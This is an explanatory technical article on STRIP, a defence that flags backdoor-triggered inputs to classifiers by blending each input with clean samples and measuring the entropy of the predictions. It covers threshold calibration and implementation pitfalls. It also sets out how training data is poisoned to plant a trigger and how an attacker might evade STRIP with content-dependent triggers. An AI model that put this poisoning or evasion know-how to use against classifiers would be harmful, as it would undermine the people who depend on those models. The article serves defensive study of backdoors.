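# STRIP: detecting backdoor-triggered inputs by blending them and measuring prediction entropy

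## Backdoor triggers and the idea behind STRIP

STRIP (STRong Intentional Perturbation) is a security test for classifiers, machine-learning models that sort images, sentences or sounds into a fixed list of classes. It runs while the classifier is in use and checks each incoming input for a backdoor trigger, a secret pattern that makes a tampered classifier return an answer the attacker chose. The test mixes the input with harmless material and feeds the mixtures to the same classifier. If the answer stays the same despite heavy mixing, STRIP flags the input. Gao, Xu and colleagues presented the method, for image classifiers only, in *STRIP* at the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC) in December 2019 and released their code. *SpeechGuard* (2026), a defence for speech-recognition models, bases its detector on the same observation.

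### How a classifier acquires a backdoor

A classifier assigns each class a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the model's weights, often millions of them, until its predictions match the labels on many examples. Nobody explicitly chooses which input features the model uses, so it can learn to use any feature that helps match the labels.

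An attacker who can alter the training data can plant such a feature. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counts it as the first backdoor poisoning attack. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training examples and falsely labels them as the target class, the class the attacker wants to see, whatever the picture shows. The pattern is the one thing these examples have in common, so the easiest way for training to fit their labels is to tie the pattern to the target class. The model learns its proper task from the rest of the data, which is normal. The resulting backdoored model ("trojaned" in the STRIP papers) behaves normally on clean inputs and gives the target class on triggered inputs, the ones that contain the trigger.

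Gu and colleagues explain what the weights must do by imagining two networks that receive the same image. One classifies the digit, the other only checks for the trigger, and a final step replaces the first network's answer whenever the second detects the trigger. The attacker cannot deliver two networks, because the customer has usually specified the architecture, so training has to combine both jobs in one set of weights. Gu and colleagues found some evidence that this happens. In a backdoored digit classifier, some first-layer filters seemed to serve only to recognise the trigger. A street-sign model had no such filters that they could find, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present.

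An attacker can choose a backdoor trigger freely, in advance, and then reuse it on any input, including physical objects in front of a camera. An adversarial example, by contrast, is usually a perturbation computed to fool a classifier on one particular input.

### Why clean test data does not reveal it

The standard measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. An attacker wants a high ASR and normal accuracy on clean inputs. The early papers already reported both. For example, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) pairs a high ASR with a test accuracy that should match that of a model trained on unpoisoned data.

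Both can be achieved together. In the *BadNets* experiments with single-target backdoors in digit readers, the error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a model without a backdoor, and sometimes below it. For street signs, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored model averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0% for the model without a backdoor, and labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When Gu and colleagues photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

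Customers normally check a delivered model by measuring its accuracy on data they have set aside. That data contains no triggers, so the part of the network that responds to the trigger stays inactive and the model scores as well as a good one. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, conclude that test accuracy cannot expose a backdoor. According to NIST, routine monitoring of performance metrics does usually catch cruder poisoning, which aims to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs.

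The customer also can't simply test for the trigger, because it can have any shape, colour and size and sit anywhere in the image, and only the attacker knows it. Checking where the data and models came from is hardly easier. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which concludes a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and third-party models that AI development now relies on.

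### What the defender has and what the attacker controls

Gao and colleagues designed STRIP for a customer who has a finished model that somebody else trained. STRIP uses only the model's class probabilities, so it doesn't need the weights or internal activations and does not depend on the architecture. The customer also has a held-out clean set, a small collection of trigger-free samples. STRIP blends these samples with the inputs it tests and also uses them to set the detection threshold. It does not need their labels.

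The customer has no triggered examples. This is the strictest condition, and it rules out some rival methods. Two defences from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, need the poisoned training samples because they look for anomalies among them. A malicious supplier is very unlikely to send those samples with the model.

Gao and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to the training data, full knowledge of the model, and a free choice of the trigger's pattern, position and size. The only thing the attacker must not control is the held-out clean set. If that set contained triggered images, blending them with an innocent input would push the model's prediction towards the target class, and the test would no longer measure whether the input itself carried a trigger.

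STRIP's original threat model covers only input-agnostic triggers, also called "class-agnostic" or "global" triggers, which cause the model to assign inputs of every class to the target class. It excludes source-specific triggers, which work only on inputs from classes the attacker has chosen. A later section covers these.

Two error rates measure a detector's performance in this setting. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs that it lets through. A false rejection is an inconvenience because it holds up a legitimate input, while a false acceptance is a successful attack. Gao and colleagues note that when both rates can't be zero, detection systems usually accept a slightly higher FRR to lower the FAR.

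### The digit 8 with and without a square

The paper introduces the method with a small example on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Acting as the attacker, Gao and colleagues stamped a nine-pixel square on the bottom-right corner of 600 of the 50,000 training digits and changed all 600 labels to 7, the target class. (The paper gives the number of remaining clean digits as 44,000, presumably a slip, since subtraction gives 49,400.) The square covers 1.15% of the image, and the poisoned digits make up 1.2% of the training set.

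That was enough to give the backdoored model an ASR of 99.86%. The model also classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, against 98.62% for a model trained without poisoned data, so it would have looked slightly better on a clean test set.

Gao and colleagues took a clean image of an 8 and separately superimposed four randomly chosen digits on it (a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7). Each mixture is a perturbed copy of the input. To a person, the mixtures look like muddles of two digits, and the model's predictions for them varied widely. When the researchers stamped the square on the same 8 and superimposed the same four digits, the model predicted 7 every time. The added 7 might explain one of those predictions, but not the other three.

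Four mixtures only illustrate the idea, so the paper repeats the test with a 7, a 0 and a 3, each with and without the square, blending each input with 1,000 randomly drawn digits. The predictions for a given input were constant with the square and spread over several digits without it. They varied even for the clean 7, which already belongs to the target class, so resembling that class is not enough to produce a constant prediction, at least for this digit.

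The same backdoored model made all of these predictions. It gave the clean 8 varying labels because nothing in the image activated the backdoor.

### From constant predictions to a score

STRIP uses Shannon entropy, in bits, to measure how spread out the class probabilities are, because comparing labels by eye does not scale. The entropy is 0 bits if one class has all the probability, 1 bit if two classes split it evenly, and about 0.47 bits if they split it 90% to 10%. With ten classes, the maximum is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, when all ten are equally likely.

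STRIP makes N perturbed copies of each incoming input, computes the entropy of the model's class probabilities for each copy, and averages the N values. This average is the entropy score, H, whose formula is in the next section. STRIP flags the input if H is at or below a fixed detection threshold. If the model's predictions are confident on every copy, the score is low, which indicates a trigger.

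### Why a strong trigger gives itself away

For a trigger to work on any input, the model's prediction must not depend on the rest of the picture. Laying a 5 over a triggered 8 changes only the rest of the picture, so the trigger will tend to keep working. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method on Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that extends STRIP to text and audio, summarizes this as "stronger the attack, easier to be detected".

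The obvious way for an attacker to evade STRIP is to make the trigger depend more on the surrounding content. Such a trigger fails on some inputs, so the attacker must accept a lower attack success rate or less freedom in where to use it.

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018), an earlier detector, exploits the same property. It first locates the region of an image that most influences the prediction, then pastes that region onto clean images and counts how many change to the suspicious class. A malicious patch changes the predictions, while a small harmless object usually does not. Locating the region relies on the patch being small and contiguous. STRIP doesn't need to locate the trigger because it blends the whole input with whole clean samples. Gao and colleagues consider this their main advantage over *SentiNet* when the trigger is large.

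The argument is persuasive but not a proof. ASR describes an intact trigger on an otherwise intact input. Superimposing a second image also fades the trigger, and a high ASR does not guarantee that the model still responds to the faded version, although it did in the MNIST example. The follow-up paper states that predictions stay constant "as long as the trigger is preserved". STRIP also requires clean inputs to lose their confident label when blended. If a clean image dominates everything laid over it, its entropy will be low and STRIP will wrongly flag it. Whether either condition holds depends on the model, the data and the way of mixing, so it has to be tested. An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train the model to violate either condition.

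### A verdict on the input, not the model

STRIP checks inputs one at a time while the model is in use. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method, instead inspects the model before deployment, searching for a small change that makes the model assign any input to one particular class. With STRIP, a backdoored model can run for months without a true alarm if nobody presents the trigger, so a lack of alarms is not evidence that the model is clean.

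An alarm is only indirect evidence about the model. Gao and colleagues write that a triggered input makes it "very likely" that the model has a backdoor, which is fair if the input really is triggered. A single flag does not establish that. At an FRR of 1%, STRIP flags about 100 of every 10,000 clean inputs, even when the model has no backdoor. If there is one triggered input among them and STRIP catches it, only one of the roughly 101 flagged inputs is a real attack. According to the follow-up paper, triggered inputs are expected to be very rare compared with legitimate ones. To draw conclusions about the model, an operator has to look at the flagged inputs together, for instance to see whether an unusual number of them received the same class or share some visible feature.

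## Computing the entropy score for an image

STRIP's computation takes about a dozen lines of code, but the programmer has to choose how to blend the images and what exactly to take the entropy of. Gao and colleagues' entropy formula does not quite match their description of it.

### The algorithm

Given an image x and a classifier with M classes, STRIP randomly draws N images, t₁ to t_N, from the held-out clean set to overlay on x. Some of these overlays may well show the same class as x. STRIP blends each overlay with a separate copy of x, which produces N perturbed copies.

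The model classifies x and the N copies in one batch. The prediction for x is the classifier's ordinary output, and the score doesn't use it. A model classifies most ordinary images with high confidence, with or without a trigger, so the entropy of that one prediction would hardly distinguish triggered images from clean ones.

For copy n, the model returns M probabilities, y_{n,1} to y_{n,M}. The copy's Shannon entropy in bits is

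$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

and the entropy score is the average over the copies:

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n$$

In pseudocode, with the threshold test at the end:

```
strip(x, clean_set, model, N, threshold):
    label = most probable class in model(x)
    draw overlays t_1 ... t_N at random from clean_set
    for n = 1 to N:
        copy_n = blend(x, t_n)
    Y = model(copy_1 ... copy_N)       # N rows, M probabilities each
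    for n = 1 to N:
        H_n = -sum over i of Y[n,i] * log2(Y[n,i])    # 0 * log2(0) = 0
    H = (H_1 + ... + H_N) / N
    flagged = (H <= threshold)
    return label, H, flagged
```

Dividing by N keeps the score between 0 and log₂ M however many copies the defender makes, so published scores can be checked against that range. *LIRA* (2021), a paper on backdoor attacks, plots STRIP scores for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, on an entropy axis that runs from 10 to 16. The maximum for 43 classes is 5.43 bits, so those scores come from some other calculation, and a threshold chosen on one scale won't work on the other. A missing division would explain the scores (with ten copies, sums of 10 to 16 correspond to averages of 1.0 to 1.6), but other changes might too.

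The summed entropy only ranks inputs from more to less suspicious. Gao and colleagues describe it as representing the chance that an input carries a trigger, but converting it into a probability would require knowing how triggered inputs score and how common they are, and the defender knows neither.

### An example with three classes

With three classes, the maximum entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the model returns the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for a perturbed copy, the three terms of the sum are 0.029, 0.066 and 0.066, and the entropy is about 0.16 bits. Most of that entropy comes from the two unlikely classes. For a copy with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the terms are 0.500, 0.521 and 0.464, and the entropy is about 1.49 bits.

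If the predictions for all ten copies of an input are like the first, H is 0.16. If one is uncertain, like the second, H is 0.29, and if two are, H is 0.43. With an illustrative threshold of 0.3, STRIP would flag the input with one uncertain copy and pass the one with two. STRIP can therefore catch a triggered input even if the trigger doesn't control the prediction for every copy.

A probability of exactly zero can break the entropy calculation in code. By convention, 0 × log₂ 0 counts as 0, but a computer evaluates log₂ 0 as minus infinity and the product as "not a number". Any comparison with that value is false, including the test "H ≤ threshold", so the input is accepted as clean. The error would let through the inputs with the most confident predictions, which STRIP is meant to catch. Near-zero probabilities occur in practice. In one experiment by Gao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection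 of small photographs in ten classes, the highest score of any triggered image was 3.04 × 10⁻¹⁷ bits. Replacing zeros with a tiny positive number before taking the logarithm prevents the error.

The example code in *Adding New Defenses*, a tutorial for the BackdoorMBTI toolkit, has no such safeguard. It also takes the logarithm of the model's output directly, which works only if that output consists of probabilities. Many classifiers written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, instead return raw scores called logits. These can be negative and don't add up to 1, so the programmer has to convert them to probabilities with the softmax function first.

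### How to blend two images

A linear blend multiplies each image by a weight and adds the results pixel by pixel:

$$\text{copy}_n = \alpha x + \beta t_n$$

Gao and colleagues blend images with OpenCV's addWeighted function, but their paper does not give the weights α and β. Anyone who wants to reproduce their scores exactly has to take the weights from their released scripts.

With α = β = 0.5, each copy is the average of two images. Every pixel stays within the valid range, usually 0 (black) to 255 (white), but both images lose half their contrast. Setting α = β = 1 instead adds the two images at full strength, so the program has to clip any value above 255 to 255.

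With plain addition, a white square trigger stays pure white under any overlay, because clipping removes the excess, but a black square vanishes, because adding the overlay to zero leaves just the overlay. Detection would therefore depend on the brightness of the trigger, which the attacker chooses. Averaging leaves the white square between mid-grey and white and the black square between black and mid-grey, so both fade but neither disappears.

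The effect of blending also depends on what the images show. MNIST digits are white strokes on black, so adding two of them looks like one digit written over another, while averaging them turns most of the strokes grey. Adding two photographs washes them out, because even two mid-grey pixels of 128 sum to more than the maximum of 255.

Whether the sum of two images is clipped depends on the library and how the pixels are stored. OpenCV clips 8-bit integers automatically. NumPy's ordinary addition wraps them around instead, so 200 plus 100 gives 44 and a bright spot turns dark. Neither library clips floating-point images. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, adding two images can produce values up to 2, brighter than anything in the training data.

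Most image classifiers also normalise their input by subtracting a mean brightness μ and dividing by a standard deviation σ. If the two weights add up to 1, blending before or after this step gives the same result:

$$\alpha\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{t_n-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{\alpha x + (1-\alpha)\,t_n - \mu}{\sigma}$$

When both images have a weight of 1, the order of blending and normalisation matters, because blending normalised images subtracts the mean twice. With a mean of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, this makes every pixel darker by half the full brightness range. Another easy mistake is clipping normalised values to the range from 0 to 1, which turns everything darker than the mean into the same grey. The safest order is to blend the raw pixels, clip them, and then preprocess the copies like any other input. The scores are comparable only if the defender treats the clean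 images used to set the threshold in the same way.

### Overlays that are too weak or too strong

When the weights add up to 1, setting α = 1 makes the overlay invisible, so every copy is x. The score is then the entropy of the model's ordinary prediction, which is low for most images, so clean inputs look like triggered ones. At α = 0, the copies contain no part of x, so any trigger is lost too. The score is then the average entropy for the held-out images, and it differs between inputs only because those images are drawn at random. It is low again because the model also classifies those clean images confidently.

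The score of a clean input is low when α, the input's weight in the blend, is near 0 or 1, and higher in between, where both images contribute substantially. A triggered input should keep a low score as α falls from 1, until the trigger becomes too faint for the model to recognise. STRIP needs a weight that makes the model's predictions on clean images uncertain without hiding the trigger, and some combinations of model and trigger may not have one.

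A defender with only clean data can compute the scores of some clean images at several weights and see where they fall towards zero. They can't check whether an unknown trigger still works after blending at a given weight. If two weights give similar clean scores, the one that favours x is probably the better choice, since any trigger would be part of x. To learn more, the defender would have to plant a backdoor in their own model, as Gao and colleagues did for their experiments.

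The number of classes also affects how much an overlay disturbs a clean input. With ten equally common classes, about one overlay in ten shows the same class as x, and the model's prediction is unlikely to change on that copy. With two classes, about half the overlays do, which lowers the entropy scores of clean inputs. This is one argument for taking overlays from an unrelated dataset.

### What the libraries do by default

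Several toolkits include STRIP, and their defaults differ. The documentation for TrojanZoo, a research library for backdoor attacks and defences, lists 64 copies and a blend weight of 0.5 on its *input_filtering* page. It does not explain which image the weight applies to, so users have to check the source code. If the formula is 0.5x + 0.5t, each copy is an average of the input x and the overlaid image t. If it is x + 0.5t, the input and its trigger keep their full strength, and pixel values can leave the valid range.

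The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators.poison_mitigation* module gives a default of 20 copies per input, whereas Gao and colleagues made 100 in their main experiments. It lists no blend weight, so users cannot tune the overlay through the documented arguments. The *detection_infer.strip* page of BackdoorBench, a benchmark of attacks and defences, describes mixing the tested samples with clean ones and recording the entropy, but gives neither a weight nor a formula.

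BackdoorMBTI departs furthest from the original. Its example adds random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each image instead of blending in a second picture. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, this much noise overwhelms the image. The example also computes one entropy per image and shows no averaging over copies, so the score depends on a single random draw.

Gao and colleagues allow perturbations other than superimposing images, but adding noise tests something slightly different. An overlaid image contains features of another class, which can change the model's prediction, and different overlays can change it in different ways. Noise only removes information. A model might assign most noisy images to the same class with high confidence, and a clean input would then get a low entropy score. The results Gao and colleagues obtained with blended images are therefore weak evidence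 of how well the noise version works, and a benchmark table that lists only "STRIP" could contain results from either version.

### Confidence and agreement

Gao and colleagues introduce entropy to express "the randomness of the predicted classes of all perturbed inputs". Their demonstration with the digit 8 fits this description, but the formula averages the entropy of each perturbed copy's prediction without comparing predictions across copies.

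Suppose that, in the three-class example, an input has three copies and the model predicts a different class for each with 98% confidence. Each copy has an entropy of 0.16 bits, so the average is also 0.16 bits. The average would be the same if the model had predicted one class for all three copies with that confidence, so STRIP would flag either input just as readily.

Averaging the probabilities before computing the entropy gives a different score. The mean prediction for these three copies is one third for each class, which has the maximum entropy, 1.58 bits. A third option is to count how often each label is the top prediction and take the entropy of those proportions, which also gives 1.58 bits here. The table compares the three scores, in bits, for four sets of three copies.

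| Predictions for the three copies | Average entropy (STRIP's formula) | Entropy of the mean prediction | Entropy of the label counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% confident, same class each time | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 98% confident, different class each time | 0.16 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) each time | 1.49 | 1.49 | 0 |
| 50%, 30% and 20%, different winner each time | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The first column tracks confidence, meaning how sure the model is about each copy on its own. The last column tracks agreement, meaning whether the copies receive the same label. The middle column combines the two, and an exact identity shows how. Writing ȳ for the mean prediction and y_n for the prediction on copy n,

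$$H(\bar{y}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y_n \,\|\, \bar{y})$$

The first term on the right is STRIP's score. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far each copy's prediction is from the mean prediction. It is zero when all the predictions are identical and positive otherwise. STRIP's formula omits this second term, which accounts for 1.42 of the 1.58 bits in the second row of the table.

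### When the difference matters

The distinction between confidence and agreement matters little if the model is usually unsure about blended clean images, because both then drop together. This seems to be the case on CIFAR-10, where clean images averaged 0.97 bits of entropy in one backdoored model and 1.11 in another, close to the 1 bit given by an even split between two classes. On GTSRB, the average was 0.53 bits.

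On MNIST, by contrast, clean digits averaged only 0.196 bits out of a possible 3.32 in the model with the square trigger. A single prediction with that entropy would be split about 97% to 3% between two digits. With that average, at most a fifth of the blended copies can have had an entropy of 1 bit or more. Yet the labels of clean digits varied in the demonstration with 1,000 overlays. The model evidently predicts a digit confidently for most blended images, and the overlay influences which digit it predicts. STRIP can still separate clean from triggered digits because triggered ones usually score even lower, but it must separate them within a narrow range just above zero, and its score doesn't measure the variation in labels that motivated the method.

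A score that includes agreement is therefore well suited to an overconfident model. The three clean and three triggered digits in that demonstration suggest that such a score would give clean and triggered inputs widely different values, though six inputs are too few to be sure.

Average entropy has an advantage when a trigger sometimes fails. Suppose the model is nearly certain of its prediction on each of 100 copies, but the trigger works on only 91, and the model picks a different wrong class for each of the other nine. The average entropy stays near zero, so STRIP flags the input. The entropy of the label counts rises to 0.72 bits, and the entropy of the mean prediction rises to about the same value. Whether these two scores still catch the input depends on how high the clean inputs score.

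Label counts, by contrast, can reveal a trigger that blending has weakened. If the target class is the top prediction for every copy but gets only 50% of the probability, as in the third row of the table, the labels still agree perfectly, while the other two scores look like those of a clean input.

### Finding out which score a program computes

The original paper defines the score as the average entropy of the individual predictions, and BackdoorMBTI's example code also computes entropy within each prediction. The documentation for TrojanZoo, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and BackdoorBench doesn't give a formula, so a user would need to test the installed version to see what it computes.

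The table above can serve as that test. The user replaces the model with a dummy function that returns the three predictions from one row, whatever images it receives, and sets N to 3. With the second row, a result of 0.16 means the code computes the average entropy, while 1.58 means it computes one of the other two scores. The third row distinguishes those two, because the result is 1.49 if the code uses the mean prediction and 0 if it uses the label counts.

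The first two rows of the test also expose a more serious error. The model's output is a table with one row per copy and one column per class, and the entropy must be computed across each row. The entropy function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, computes it down each column by default. The result then measures how evenly each class's probability is spread over the copies. This is highest when the prediction never changes, so a detector with this mistake treats constant predictions as benign. The first row of the test gives an average of 1.58 bits over the three columns, and the second gives 0.16.

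### When the model returns only labels

Some services return a predicted label and no probabilities. STRIP's formula is then out of reach, and so is the entropy of the mean prediction, but the defender can still count labels. If class i wins a share q_i of the N copies, the score is

$$H_{\text{label}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i \log_2 q_i$$

The share of copies that receive the most common label is an even simpler substitute. Unlike entropy, this share is suspicious when it is high.

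Label entropy is coarse. With ten copies, it is 0 if all the labels agree and 0.47 bits if one differs, with no possible values in between. With 100 copies, one differing label gives 0.08 bits. Many inputs can also tie at 0. If 4% of clean inputs keep the same label on every copy, no threshold can bring the false rejection rate below 4% unless the detector rejects nothing. More copies help because a clean input's label is more likely to change on at least one of them, but a triggered input's label is also more likely to change.

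A service that returns the label along with its probability is much more useful. If the top class has probability p, and p is at least one half, the copy's entropy lies between two limits. It is lowest when a single other class holds the remainder and highest when the remainder is spread evenly over the other classes. For p = 0.98 and ten classes, the limits are 0.14 and 0.20 bits, which are close enough together to approximate STRIP's score. For p = 0.5 they are 1 and 2.58 bits, a wide range but far above the near-zero scores that STRIP flags.

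## Setting the threshold from clean data

The defender has no triggered inputs, so they must set the detection threshold using clean ones. They run STRIP on a batch of held-out clean inputs and choose a threshold so that only a small share of the scores, say 1%, are at or below it. If future clean inputs score like this batch, STRIP will wrongly flag about 1% of them.

### The error rate that clean scores control

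This procedure sets the FRR, but clean data can't be used to estimate the FAR, which depends on how triggered inputs score. Gao, Kim and colleagues extended STRIP to text and audio as STRIP-ViTA. In their tests at an FRR of 1%, the FAR was 0% for a CIFAR-10 model and 19.6% for a model that sorts consumer complaints about financial services into ten categories.

More clean data would not show how many triggered inputs the detector will catch. In *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) treat detection as a hypothesis test in which "clean" is the default, and point out that nobody can prove a detection rate without some assumption about how triggered inputs are distributed.

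The defender does know that raising the threshold can only lower the FAR and raise the FRR, so it makes sense to start from the number of false alarms the operator can handle. If a system receives 10,000 inputs a day and its staff can review 300 alarms, an FRR of 3% is manageable, and setting it to 1% out of habit needlessly reduces detection.

### One threshold per model

Entropy scores on clean inputs differ too much between models for one model's threshold to work on another. At an FRR of 1%, the thresholds that Gao and colleagues report for their original image models range from 0.0235 bits on MNIST to 0.38 bits on CIFAR-10. If a defender reused the 0.28-bit threshold from one of the CIFAR-10 models, it would flag about 9% of clean traffic signs in the GTSRB model and 87% of clean digits in the MNIST model with the square trigger. These estimates use the published means and standard deviations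 and assume roughly normal scores.

Models with the same architecture and task can need different thresholds. Gao and colleagues trained five CIFAR-10 models that differed only in how transparent the trigger was in the poisoned images. The thresholds for a false rejection rate of 0.5% ranged from 0.10 to 0.22 bits.

The supplement to *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023), a paper on a rival detector, tests STRIP when a defender must use one threshold against all attacks. That threshold is the average of the best thresholds for each attack, so finding it requires triggered examples. STRIP classified about 68% of inputs correctly on convolutional networks and 62% on vision transformers, compared with about 50% for guessing. The shared threshold explains only part of the low accuracy. For three of the seven attacks on one CIFAR-10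 model, even the best threshold for that attack flagged practically every input, clean or triggered.

Calibrating the threshold on the deployed model avoids the problem and requires no other models. Neural Cleanse, by contrast, uses a global threshold. Gao and colleagues note that users have to train reference models, with and without backdoors, to find it. Users who can do that could perhaps have trained their own classifier instead.

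### Fitting a normal distribution

The original STRIP paper assumes that clean scores follow a normal distribution. The defender computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ, chooses an FRR q, and sets the threshold at the matching percentile:

$$T = \mu + z_q\,\sigma$$

Here z_q is the point that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. It is −2.05 for 2%, −2.33 for 1% and −2.58 for 0.5%. For the CIFAR-10 model with a small patch as trigger, μ is 0.97 and σ is 0.30, so the threshold for 1% is 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27 bits. The paper reports 0.28, and rounding in the published mean and standard deviation can explain the difference. The same calculation comes close for the other models:

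| Model and trigger | Mean | Standard deviation | Calculated threshold at 1% FRR | Reported threshold | FRR at which the calculated threshold reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.4% |
| MNIST, heart | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.0235 | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.06% |
| CIFAR-10, large patch | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.02% |
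| GTSRB, small patch | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.3% |

The last column shows the weakness of the method, which fits a normal distribution that extends below zero even though entropy cannot be negative. For the MNIST model with the square, the fitted curve places 0.4% of clean digits at negative entropies. Gao and colleagues report in a footnote that an FRR of 0.05% gave a negative threshold, so they did not evaluate it. The formula gives about −0.05 bits. A detector with that threshold never flags anything, so its FAR is 100%.

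The normal fit can be inaccurate well before the threshold turns negative. Gao and colleagues justify the normal assumption by the look of their histograms, but a histogram mostly shows the middle of a distribution, while the threshold depends on roughly the lowest 1%. A better check is to compare the fit with the lowest observed scores. On CIFAR-10, the fit is reasonably good by this check. With the small patch, the lowest of 2,000 clean scores was 0.029 bits, a little over three standard deviations below the mean, about as low as expected from a normal distribution.

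Clean scores on spoken digits don't always follow a normal distribution. For one speech model in the STRIP-ViTA paper, the sorted clean scores gave thresholds of 0.0956 bits at a false rejection rate (FRR) of 5% and 0.0663 bits at 3%. A normal curve through those two points would put the 0.5% threshold at −0.02 bits, but the sorted scores put it at 0.019.

### Ranking the clean scores

Gao, Kim and colleagues dropped the assumption that clean scores are normally distributed. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one at a chosen rank as the threshold. With 2,000 clean inputs, the 10th lowest score gives an FRR of 0.5%, the 20th gives 1% and the 100th gives 5%. This method works whatever the shape of the distribution, and the threshold can never be negative.

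For an FRR of 0%, STRIP sets the threshold at the lowest clean score. Since it flags scores at or below the threshold, it still rejects the clean input with that score. It will also occasionally reject new clean inputs that score even lower. If no scores are tied, the chance that a new clean input scores below all n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1), or about 0.05% when n is 2,000.

The FRRs in the STRIP-ViTA tables were also chosen in advance. Each threshold was set using the same clean inputs that appeared in the test, so exactly 1% of them fell at or below the threshold for a 1% FRR. The tables don't show what share of new clean inputs the detector would have flagged.

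### Clean inputs with stray low scores

If the threshold is set by ranking clean inputs by entropy, a few with abnormally low entropy can make it too low. Gao, Kim and colleagues found this in a complaint classifier in which they had planted ten backdoors, one for each class. When they set the FRR to 0.5% or 1%, the FAR was very high for some triggers, which they traced to a few clean complaints with entropy close to zero. At an FRR of 5%, the FAR was below 3% for all ten triggers.

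Suppose 12 of 2,000 clean inputs score almost zero. An FRR of 0.5% sets the threshold at the 10th lowest score, which is one of the 12, so triggered inputs with slightly higher scores are accepted. At an FRR of 1%, the threshold is the 20th lowest score, which is not one of the 12 but is still lower than it would be without them. At 5%, it is the 100th lowest score, which the 12 hardly affect.

The normal fit instead pushes the FRR above the 1% target. If the other scores look like those of the CIFAR-10 model, adding the 12 outliers lowers the fitted 1% threshold only from 0.27 to 0.25 bits. The detector still detects triggered inputs about as well, but it flags all 12 outliers plus most of the ordinary inputs it would have flagged without them, so the actual FRR is about 1.4%.

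STRIP-ViTA says in a footnote that more clean samples would eliminate the problem, because clean inputs with such low entropy are rare. That is true only if the original batch happened to contain an unusually large share of them. If they make up 0.6% of all clean inputs, a batch of 20,000 will contain about 120. The threshold for rejecting 0.5% of clean inputs will then be the 100th lowest entropy, which still belongs to one of these inputs.

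Low-entropy strays will keep arriving in service and STRIP will flag them, so deleting them before setting the threshold understates the FRR. Removing 12 and setting the threshold at the 20th lowest entropy of the rest is the same as setting it at the 32nd lowest of the original 2,000, which gives an FRR of 1.6%. That trade-off may be worthwhile, as long as the operator records the FRR as 1.6%.

Held-out inputs with unusually low entropy are worth inspecting before setting the threshold. Some may be near-empty texts or images that dominate any overlay, and others may be triggered inputs included by mistake. If the set contains 20 triggered inputs among 2,000, that is enough to put the 1% threshold at the score of a triggered input.

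### How far the true FRR can be from the setting

A batch of clean inputs is a random sample, so a threshold that flags exactly 1% of the batch will flag somewhat more or less of the clean inputs that follow. If the defender uses the k-th lowest of n scores, and the scores have no ties, the true FRR follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. With q as the intended rate, its standard deviation is approximately

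$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

For q = 1%, this gives 0.22 percentage points with 2,000 clean inputs and 0.70 with 200. The table shows the range that contains the true rate in 95% of cases. Its last column gives a more cautious choice, the highest rank at which the defender can be at least 95% sure that the true FRR is no more than 1%.

| Clean inputs | Rank for a nominal 1% | Standard deviation (percentage points) | 95% range of the true FRR | Rank for 95% confidence in at most 1% |
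|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2nd | 0.70 | 0.1% to 2.8% | none |
| 1,000 | 10th | 0.31 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 5th |
| 2,000 | 20th | 0.22 | 0.6% to 1.5% | 13th |
| 10,000 | 100th | 0.10 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 84th |

On a system that receives 10,000 clean inputs a day, a threshold set from 200 clean samples could produce anywhere from about 12 to 280 false alarms a day. Being 95% confident that the false rejection rate (FRR) is at most 1% takes at least 299 samples, even if the threshold is set at the lowest entropy among them.

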